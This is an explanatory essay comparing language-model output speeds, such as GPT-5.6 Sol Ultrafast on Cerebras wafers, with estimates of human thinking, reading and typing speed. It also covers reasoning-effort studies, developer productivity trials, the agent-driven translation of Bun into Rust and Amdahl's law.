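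These figures come from the seller. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that both are maximums, and that OpenAI hasn't published a method that would show how many requests reach them. The rate also excludes the time before the answer begins. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), Cerebras, the chip maker that runs the service, compares it with rival models. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI services independently, supplied the rivals' speeds but not the 750 figure.

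GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, is slower. Its own Ultrafast mode produces up to 300 tokens a second, eight times the normal speed for writing code, according to *OpenAI запускает новый тарифный план за 500 долларов* on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua.

| Service | Tokens per second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 750 divided by 14, from OpenAI |
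| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | up to about 134 | 2.5 times Standard, from Diario TI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI's claim |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 750 divided by 11, from Er |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fast | about 150 | 750 divided by 5, from Er |
| GPT-6 Astra, normal speed | about 38 | 300 divided by 8, from 24tv.ua |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 300 | Press report by 24tv.ua |

The derived rates are rough, because each is one rounded maximum divided by another. But they suggest that leading models still produce about 40 to 70 tokens a second unless the customer uses a faster service.

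### Keeping the weights on the chip

Cerebras (2026) attributes the 750 tokens to where the model's weights are stored. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips and put most of the memory on separate chips. Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one processor, with 44 gigabytes of fast memory next to its 900,000 cores. Together, the cores can read this memory at 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

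GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of its layers. A token's intermediate results pass from wafer to wafer until the last one produces the output. This removes most of the waiting that slows a group of ordinary chips, because a layer no longer has to combine results from many separate chips.

Erdil's figure of 100 microseconds assumes a processor that reads its weights from separate memory and does enough arithmetic per read to stay well used. At 750 tokens a second, a whole pass takes 1.33 milliseconds. If the model does 200 multiplications one after another, as in his example, each takes less than 7 microseconds on average. Reading the weights takes very little of the pass, because a wafer can read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds, whereas an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes. Most of the remaining time must go to arithmetic, the cache,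 and moving results across and between wafers, so more memory bandwidth would do little to shorten it.

This speed requires more space, since a model with 440 gigabytes of weights would fill ten wafers but could fit on six H100s. Only one wafer works on a given request at any moment, so the operator needs several requests in progress to keep the others busy. Cerebras says it runs the same weights at the same precision as the standard service, which would mean customers lose no quality.

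OpenAI hadn't announced a price for GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode when it opened the preview to a small group of customers. Astra's requires a $500-a-month subscription. Faster output also costs more on ordinary chips. Erdil estimates that a million tokens from Llama 3 70B cost about $0.11 when an H100 is fully used, but $0.70 at 83 tokens a second, because the chip's arithmetic units are idle most of the time at that speed.

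### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023, Jacob Steinhardt predicted how fast language models would be in 2030. He estimated that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute, and found that GPT-4 wrote at about the same rate. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a 50% chance that the speed would be between half and 20 times that of humans. He also said that an operator willing to pay more per token could run the same model at 125 times human speed.

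On Steinhardt's scale, five times human speed is 42 tokens a second, so GPT-5.6 Sol's implied standard rate already exceeds it. Ultrafast's 750 tokens a second is 90 times human speed, far outside his range. He had expected little practical benefit beyond five times. According to Epoch AI, developers used to consider a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, at about 10 tokens a second, but models now reason at length and work in loops where nobody reads every token.

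The figure of 125 times comes from a calculation in Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022). Multiplying a block of weights by a batch of inputs involves three dimensions: the height and width of the block and the number of inputs. If the operator halves all three, each chip has an eighth of the arithmetic to do but a quarter of the data to move. If moving data is the bottleneck, the multiplication finishes four times as fast, but the chip does half as much arithmetic per second, so each token costs twice as much. In general, raising the cost per token k-fold raises the speed k²-fold. With k = 5, a model that starts at five times human speed reaches 125 times human speed.

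Steinhardt says that he leaves latency out of this trade and that it would eventually become the limit. Erdil's paper shows that it already is, at least on Nvidia hardware. Smaller blocks take less time to read and multiply, but the fixed delays stay the same or grow as more chips are used. In his full model, each of the four steps per layer takes about 4 microseconds to start the calculation and 6.8 to start the exchange between chips. Over 80 layers, these delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to about 290 tokens a second. A model running at 125 times human speed has less than one millisecond per token.

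Speculative decoding raises the limit because several tokens share one set of delays. Even so, Erdil's maximum for Llama 3 70B is 189 tokens a second, about 23 times Steinhardt's human rate. His maximum for GPT-4, assuming a reported version of its design, is 106 tokens a second, or about 13 times the human rate. Steinhardt estimated 0.7 milliseconds per token for a 70-billion-parameter model on A100s, or about 1,400 tokens a second. He counted two multiplications per layer where Erdil counts four, and allowed 1.5 microseconds of delay for each where Erdil allows nearly 11. OpenAI has come close to 125 times human speed by changing the hardware, not by spreading a model over more of the chips Steinhardt had in mind.

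At three quarters of a word per token, the new rate of 750 tokens a second is about 560 words a second. That is slightly faster than Agent-4, a fictional model in the *AI 2027* scenario, runs in September 2027. But the scenario's company runs hundreds of thousands of copies of its models at such speeds, while Ultrafast is a limited preview that OpenAI will expand as it gets more hardware.

### What a thousand copies can share

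Serial speed and throughput differ so much because one reading of the weights can serve many users. Steinhardt gives the example of a small 16-layer network on a single A100. With one input, reading the weights takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6 microseconds. With 256 inputs at once, the whole calculation takes about 400 microseconds. Throughput rises about 200-fold, and each user waits only slightly longer.

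Providers therefore run large batches. Erdil's most economical arrangement for GPT-4 uses 100 chips to serve 213 requests at a time. Each user receives 61 tokens a second. The system produces about 13,000 tokens a second in total, but no single user could get an answer at that speed.

Many copies of a model can share work that divides into separate parts. In Er's test, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. No question depends on another, so 2,500 copies of the slower model could have finished in the time its longest answer took. Chess is similar, because many processors can examine different lines of play. Erdil mentions that Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but needed a supercomputer. Engines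 on ordinary computers would have needed vastly more time per move to play as well.

Copies can also make separate attempts at one problem, provided there is a way to recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of a thousand copies will almost certainly find a solution. But copies of one model often make the same mistake, as Pushkin and Abbé found with their puzzles, and then a thousand attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. Each attempt also takes as long as the model needs to generate its chain of thought.

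Extra copies of a model don't help much with tracing a fault through a program, where the result of one test often determines what to test next. Most tasks combine steps that must be done in order with steps that can be divided among copies. Suppose a task needs 100,000 tokens, of which 20,000 have to come in order. One copy at 50 tokens a second needs 33 minutes. A thousand copies at that speed need just under seven, nearly all of it for the 20,000 ordered tokens. A single copy at 750 tokens a second finishes in a little over two minutes, although the thousand slower copies together produce tokens 67 times as fast. The thousand copies finish sooner only if less than about 7% of the tokens have to come in order.

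This is also the central issue in a disagreement in the thread about which measure matters for the pace of history. Erdil prefers throughput, and would say that AI thinks faster than humanity in an important sense once all AI systems together do far more computation than all human brains. Another commenter replied that more throughput doesn't straightforwardly speed history up, but that a researcher who thinks 10 to 100 times faster could fit decades of work into a year. Erdil's measure is the better guide if most research divides into separate questions. But if research consists mainly of long chains in which each result decides the next question, a few fast copies matter more than the hundreds of thousands of slow ones that a company can already run.

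## How can a model's thinking time be compared with a person's?

Expressing 54 or 750 tokens a second as a multiple of human speed requires a human rate to divide by, but nobody can count thoughts directly. Psychologists instead measure how long people take to respond, how fast they read, speak and type, and how much information their actions carry. The choice of measure can change the multiple more than tenfold.

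### What response time includes

Response time, the interval between seeing a problem and answering it, is the nearest human counterpart to wall-clock time for a single question, but only part of it is reasoning. Davidson (2026) notes in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* that response time also includes taking in the display, reading, paying attention and moving a hand to answer. Some people who take online surveys also rush through questions that others consider carefully. One person's time on one question is therefore very noisy, so researchers average over many people and many questions.

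Most people can also answer faster by accepting more mistakes, so a response time is hard to interpret without an error rate. Suppose someone solves 60% of a set of puzzles with 20 seconds for each, and 90% with two minutes. A model that solves 90% in 30 seconds each is four times as fast as this person at 90% accuracy. Someone who compared only the times could pick the 20-second figure and conclude that the model was slower.

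### Reading, speaking and typing

Rates in words per minute are easier to compare with tokens per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words a minute for reading non-fiction in English. The recommended pace for narrating a presentation is 160, and an advanced typist manages 120. Researchers in Finland who analysed 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024).

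The table compares these rates, and the two estimates of thinking speed from Steinhardt and *AI 2027*, with GPT-5.6 Sol's implied standard speed and its Ultrafast maximum. The conversion rate is three quarters of a word per token.

| Human activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Model at 54 tokens a second | Model at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 | 1.1 | 48 times as fast | 660 times as fast |
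| Typing, advanced | 120 | 2.7 | 20 times | 280 times |
| Narrating a presentation | 160 | 3.6 | 15 times | 210 times |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 10 times | 140 times |
| Thinking, Steinhardt's estimate | 380 | 8.4 | 6 times | 90 times |
| Thinking, assumption in *AI 2027* | 600 | 13.3 | 4 times | 56 times |

The same service is therefore 4 to 48 times as fast as a person, depending on the comparison. Typing speed is a fair comparison if the task is to produce text, but it is limited by how fast people can move their fingers. Reading speed measures how fast people take in someone else's finished thoughts, which is usually easier than coming up with them. Only the last two rows are about thinking, and neither gives a measured speed.

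Thinking may not be measurable in words. Xie and Alanwar review evidence that human thought can happen without language. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and work out what other people believe. Healthy adults who report little inner speech do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but equally well on other tasks. If much human reasoning happens without words, a figure such as 10 words a second leaves that reasoning out.

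### Ten bits a second

The best-known attempt to measure human thinking speed without counting words uses bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can pick out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, make a first estimate from the game Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the other player has chosen among about a million things, which is about 20 bits. Choosing takes that player a few seconds, so the rate is at most about 10 bits a second.

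The general method is to work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, leave out differences that don't matter to the task, and convert the result to bits. An advanced typist writes two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

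In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister put it more simply by saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key because, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, only differences that change the outcome of the task count as information.

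Slow finger movements might explain the low figure, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, or 65 bits, and a recent record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards contains about 226 bits, and the record for memorising it is 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second. The record holder for memorising binary digits recalled 1,467 after five minutes of study, or 4.9 bits a second.

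People process information at a similar rate when making simple choices. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on human limits and machines, describes Hick's law, under which the time people need to choose rises linearly with the information in the set of options. Zheng and Meister put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second. Doubling the number of equally likely options, such as from two to four, adds one bit and therefore about a fifth of a second.

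Zheng and Meister searched published studies and record books for tasks from which they could calculate a rate, as Neith explains in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, an article in Caltech's magazine. They ran no new experiments. Their table ranges from 4.9 bits a second to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45 and speech in 17 languages at 39. A factor of four or five matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether a model is 10 or 50 times as fast as a person, but it doesn't matter for Zheng and Meister's main question, which is why people act on only about one in every 100 million bits that reach their senses.

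### Objections to the estimate

The main published objection is a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the pair argue that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of the body, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

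Part of this dispute is about what counts as noise. Zheng and Meister can leave out the force of a keystroke because it doesn't change the typed page. By the same rule, they should count small differences in force when somebody stumbles, because those differences decide whether the person falls.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They consider kittens raised in surroundings painted with vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens learned the new range of angles perfectly, they learned only about two bits of information. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the brain unconsciously stores huge amounts of visual detail, but it doesn't address balance or walking. Meister told Neith that he knew of no proven case in which unconscious processing let someone learn or respond much faster than expected.

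The objection matters little for comparisons with language models, because the models do the sort of work that people do deliberately. Sauerbrei himself called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, raised a more relevant doubt. He suggested to Neith that existing experiments may not show everything the slow part of the brain can do, and said he would like to see studies of much more complicated tasks that people become extremely good at.

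Hard reasoning is such a task, and the bit rate is a poor measure of it. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves produces at most five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. The same player would have a rate a thousand times higher when typing out the score sheet. Similarly, a model that writes 30,000 tokens before picking one of four answers delivers only two bits, however good its reasoning was.

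Applying the typist's arithmetic to the model's chain of thought instead gives about 200 bits a second at 54 tokens a second, or 20 times the human figure. But this only repeats the comparison with typing in different units. It also breaks Zheng and Meister's rule, because a model can word its chain of thought in many ways and still reach the same answer.

The estimate is more useful as evidence about parallel work. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, each at 10 bits a second, and that nobody knows why they can't. A company can run 1,000 copies of a model to look into 1,000 separate questions at once, while a person has to take them one at a time or find other people to help.

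### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

Researchers can also ask whether a model spends more effort on the problems that take people longer. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An early version of their paper, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025 covers seven.

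The team gave volunteers and reasoning models the same problems. The seven tasks were arithmetic in figures, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?), intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers timed the volunteers to the millisecond and counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1, and other open-weights models gave consistent results.

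The researchers reported the match as a correlation, r, which is 1 if the two measures rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Davidson reports that r within a task ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.57. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between problems. When the researchers compared the averages for whole tasks, r rose to 0.97. Arithmetic required the least thinking from both people and models, and ARC required the most.

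The figure of 0.97 comes from only seven points, so it isn't conclusive. Averages also hide the many problems on which people and models differ. The within-task figure is the better guide to whether a particular problem is hard for a model for the same reasons it is hard for a person.

Both figures are evidence about relative effort, not speed. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that the researchers didn't compare processing times because those depend more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Suppose people need 5 seconds for one problem and 50 for another, and a model writes 300 and 3,000 tokens. At 54 tokens a second, the model takes about 6 and 56 seconds, slightly longer than the people. At 750 tokens a second, it takes 0.4 and 4 seconds. The correlation between the people's times and the model's token counts is the same at both speeds.

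Davidson's experiment shows why one can't simply convert tokens into human seconds. He showed 1,854 people 15 pairs each of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. He made some choices harder by putting the same slur in both posts, so that people had to look at other details, such as the topic or the replies.

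People took about 31% longer when the slurs matched, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used 51% more tokens and Qwen 3.5 9B used 306% more. If 100 Qwen tokens equaled one human second on the easier pairs, a second on the harder pairs would equal about 310 tokens. For Gemini, starting from the same rate, it would equal about 115. All six models used more tokens on the pairs that took people longer, but the size of the increase varied.

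The correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but rose to 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of language. Most of the variation in a single response time evidently comes from things other than the difficulty he controlled, so a chain of thought predicts very poorly how long a particular person will take over a particular case.

### The exchange in PNAS

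Three groups of critics wrote to PNAS in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, as a bird and a car can. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. They claim only that people and models both spend more effort on problems that require it, however each works internally, and they think this similarity is worth explaining.

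Vankov and colleagues thought the models might just have learned how much text usually goes with each type of problem. They varied the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, and found a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote a long chain of thought for "2 + 2 = ?". De Varda and colleagues replied that chain length is linked to accuracy and does increase with a problem's complexity, but that even a trivial sum requires some minimum amount of text.

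The last critic, Yueqing Hu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, doubted that the chain of thought is faithful, and the swapped maze records also gave reason for doubt. The reply was that the chain's length can show how demanding a problem is even if the chain isn't faithful. That seems right for predicting human response times, though it leaves open what the number of tokens measures.

Hu and Tianhong Wang then gave six of the seven tasks, all but ARC, to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort. The correlation with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks, and between tasks it was about 0.89 at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that models learn during training how to divide their effort, and that changing the effort setting at the time of use doesn't alter that division.

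But the effort setting hardly changed the length of the chains. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost exactly the same amount at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang say that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting fails to change the length, so this part of the experiment shows very little. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A value below one third would have been moderate evidence that effort makes no difference, but theirs were inconclusive, at between 0.41 and 0.43.

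Their arithmetic results are a better answer to Vankov and colleagues. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as two numbers against three, or sums with and without carrying. Models produced more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down reliably when the sums were in figures but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. A model that wrote a fixed amount of text for each type of problem wouldn't show this pattern. But written working for a sum with carrying includes an extra step, so the result may show only that both people and models have to do that step.

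Training seems to matter. Hu and Wang cite earlier work by Hu and others on distillation, in which a smaller model learns by copying the written reasoning of a larger one. The smaller models still wrote long chains of thought, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they had learned from, so a model can learn to write at length without learning which problems require it.

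### When long thinking is a bad sign

If models write more about harder problems, long chains of thought will often end in wrong answers even if the extra length does no harm. For example, a model might solve 95% of easy problems with 2,000 tokens each and 40% of hard ones with 20,000. Its long answers would be wrong 60% of the time, compared with 5% for its short ones, but cutting the long ones short might make them wrong even more often.

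People are also slow on problems they are likely to get wrong, yet they would do worse if hurried. To find out whether longer thinking itself lowers accuracy, a researcher has to change only the length of thinking on the same problem.

The experiments with GPT-OSS came close to this but fell short because the effort setting changed so little. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested models on 115 tasks with strings of symbols, such as deciding whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They arranged the tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. A task's difficulty affected both how long the models reasoned and how often they succeeded. Using more computation when answering consistently helped, with no hard ceiling, but making the models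 reliable enough for practical use would have taken a prohibitive amount of it. An ordinary program does the same tasks with orders of magnitude less work.

On these tasks, more thinking helped, but not enough to justify the time. Elsewhere it was wasted, as on the easy puzzles of Shojaee and colleagues and the empty mazes of Valmeekam and colleagues. These results mean that an unusually long chain is a good reason to check the answer, though they don't prove that additional thinking turns right answers into wrong ones. Davidson suggests using chain length to pick out difficult moderation cases for people to review.

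### Time per correct result

Wrong answers take up time too, so a useful comparison has to count them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get a success. With perfect checking, the expected time to a correct result is

T = (N/r + tools + checking) / p

where N is the number of tokens per attempt and r is the number of tokens per second. "Tools" is the time the model waits for other programs, and "checking" is the time it takes to find out whether the answer is right.

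Suppose a problem takes a person 10 minutes and a model 30,000 tokens, with no tools. These two figures don't come from any experiment. At 54 tokens a second, the model takes 556 seconds, or a little over 9 minutes, which is slightly less than the person. At 750 tokens a second, it takes 40 seconds and is 15 times as fast as the person.

Now suppose that only half the model's answers are right, and that somebody needs 5 minutes to check each one.

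| Expected time to a correct result | At 54 tokens a second | At 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, no checking | 556 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Always right, 5 minutes of checking | 856 seconds | 340 seconds |
| Right half the time, 5 minutes of checking per attempt | 1,711 seconds | 680 seconds |
| Right half the time, 10 seconds of automatic checking per attempt | 1,131 seconds | 100 seconds |

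In the third row, the faster model needs 680 seconds, while the person needs 600. The model writes almost 14 times as fast as the slower model but finishes only two and a half times as fast. Even a model that wrote instantly would only match the person, because checking alone would take 600 seconds. Faster checking would save far more time. If a program can test an answer in 10 seconds, the faster model finishes in 100 seconds, even though it is wrong half the time.

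Running many attempts at once saves little time if one person has to check them all. Even with plenty of answers ready after 40 seconds, the checker still goes through two on average, so the expected total only falls from 680 seconds to 640. The actual time also varies a good deal by chance. At a success rate of one half, a quarter of problems need more than two attempts, and one in eight needs more than three.

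The formula underestimates the model's time if its attempts aren't independent. A success rate of 50% can mean that the model solves every problem half the time, or that it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, in which case trying again is useless. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they often repeat a mistake. If the checker misses some errors, T is only the time until the checker accepts an answer, which may be wrong.

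But the example is also biased against the model, because it assumes the person's first answer is correct and doesn't need checking. Suppose the person is right 90% of the time and their answers need the same 5 minutes of checking. Their expected time is then (600 + 300)/0.9, or 1,000 seconds, so the faster model again takes less time. Many comparisons of people and machines count checking on only one side, and in this example that choice alone determines whether the person or the model is faster.

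### Conditions for a fair comparison

The model and the person need the same task, instructions and background material, and neither should have seen the problem before. A model may have seen it in training, and a person can be fast because they recently solved something very similar. The result also depends on which people take part. Zheng and Meister used champions for some of their estimates, whereas de Varda and colleagues used volunteers, and a model could easily be slower than the champions but faster than the volunteers.

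The model and the person have to meet the same quality standard, which the researcher should set before the test starts. If the task has a correct answer, one checker can mark both answers without knowing whose they are. Where people reasonably disagree, as in Davidson's moderation task, judges have to agree on what is good enough, or a comparison of times has no clear meaning. Giving the model and the person several time limits and reporting accuracy at each is better still, since the model may be ahead after one minute but behind after an hour.

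Access to tools can alone determine which side is faster. A model that can run code can solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi in a few seconds, while a person would need most of a day to write out the moves by hand. But a person with a computer could run the same program. Neither side should have tools in a test of unaided thinking, but both should have their usual tools in a test of who would finish the work sooner.

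The clock should start when each side receives the task and stop when a result passes the check. The person's time includes reading the question, which is already part of a measured response time. The model's time includes waiting in a queue, the delay before the first token, failed attempts, and the time people spend writing the prompt or reading the answers. Researchers should also report the human working time separately. If a model takes an hour but needs only two minutes of somebody's attention, that person can do something else for the other 58 minutes.

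## Does faster reasoning get whole jobs done sooner?

A model that answers a question faster than a person may not finish a whole job sooner. Jobs last hours or months and involve much besides reasoning, such as waiting for a test to run or getting a colleague to approve a change. In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, gave people and agents equal time on the same machine-learning research problems, in a benchmark called RE-Bench. Agents did better when each side had two hours, but people did better with more time. Because the winner depended on the deadline, the result can't be expressed as a single multiple of human speed.

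Most later studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, and nearly all of them are about software.

### Trials with programmers

In early trials, programmers worked faster with AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as its user types, by having programmers write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the speedups in this and similar trials at 21% to 56%. A larger study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined experiments on 4,867 developers at three companies. Those with access to AI suggestions completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

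METR then ran a trial on work that developers had planned to do anyway, and this time AI slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

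The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been very small. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is harder to dismiss, and it is a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found it plausible that early-2025 models slowed developers down on tasks of this kind, but warned against reading more into the result.

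Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also deterred some people. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks its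 estimates of the time saved are probably too low.

The size of this underestimate is guesswork. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches 20% by making deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers. It does not present 20% as a best guess.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while an agent was running. A task can therefore take longer from start to finish but need less of the developer's own time.

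### Eleven days to translate Bun

A recent example of a large job done quickly is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at the peak. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at standard prices and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand.

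That estimate is the only comparison available, because no team did the work by hand. Sumner says his own team would never have done it that way. A year is about 33 times as long as 11 days, but both figures come from Sumner, who has an interest in the result. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

The agents spent very little of the 11 days writing the first version. According to the project's log, they added nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, in 48 of their 6,502 recorded changes. The finished translation had about a million lines. None of the code worked at first, and the agents spent the remaining ten days getting it to compile, run and pass its tests. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, and later 972 test files were failing.

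Sumner's token count also shows that the job depended little on writing speed. The agents wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, or about 730 a second together. If 64 copies ran throughout, each averaged only 11 tokens a second. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which writes about 68 tokens a second by the figure derived earlier from Er's comparison. At that speed, the copies would have been writing for about a sixth of the time. Reading code and waiting for compilers, tests and disks must account for much of the rest. Sumner had forgotten to raise a limit on the machine's disk speed, and a single slow search could hold up every agent for minutes.

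The ratio also depends on when the job counts as finished. The team merged the new code into the main version of Bun on 14 May. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using it on 17 June, 45 days after the start. On 19 July, the software developer Willison (2026) found that Bun's latest full release was still the version from 12 May, written in Zig. A year is about eight times as long as 45 days, and less than five times as long as the 77 days to 19 July. These smaller ratios may understate the agents' speed advantage, since a human team would also have needed time for testing after the merge.

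### Amdahl's law

A simple formula from computer engineering gives the most that a whole job can gain when only part of it gets faster. Let the job take one unit of time, and let p be the share of that time that AI can speed up, by a factor of s. The rest takes as long as before, so the new time is (1 − p) + p/s, and the whole job runs faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If half of a job runs 100 times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of its original time, so it finishes 1.98 times as fast. Even if that half took no time at all, the job would finish only twice as fast.

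| Share of the job that speeds up | That part runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Going from 10 to 100 times the speed makes very little difference in the first row and a large difference in the last. For most jobs, how much of the work AI can do matters more than how fast it does it. In the Bun port, if agents spent a sixth of their time writing, a model that wrote instantly would have finished at most 1.2 times as fast.

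The law assumes that AI adds no work, but people have to write instructions, wait, and read what comes back. If this extra work takes a share c of the original time, the new time as a fraction of the original is (1 − p) + p/s + c. In the example where half the job runs 100 times faster, any c above 0.495 makes the whole job slower. A c of about 0.69 would produce the 19% slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured. These numbers illustrate how a job can take longer even when AI generates code quickly, but they don't show what happened in the trial.

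### Where the saved time goes

In companies, much of the time saved on writing code is lost waiting for someone to check it. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

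The company roughly met the target. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, but AI accounted for only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer before and after taking up AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month, their main estimate was a 46% gain. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had a lot of new code.

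The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took 22% longer from first commit to completion than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways other than size, so AI isn't necessarily the cause.

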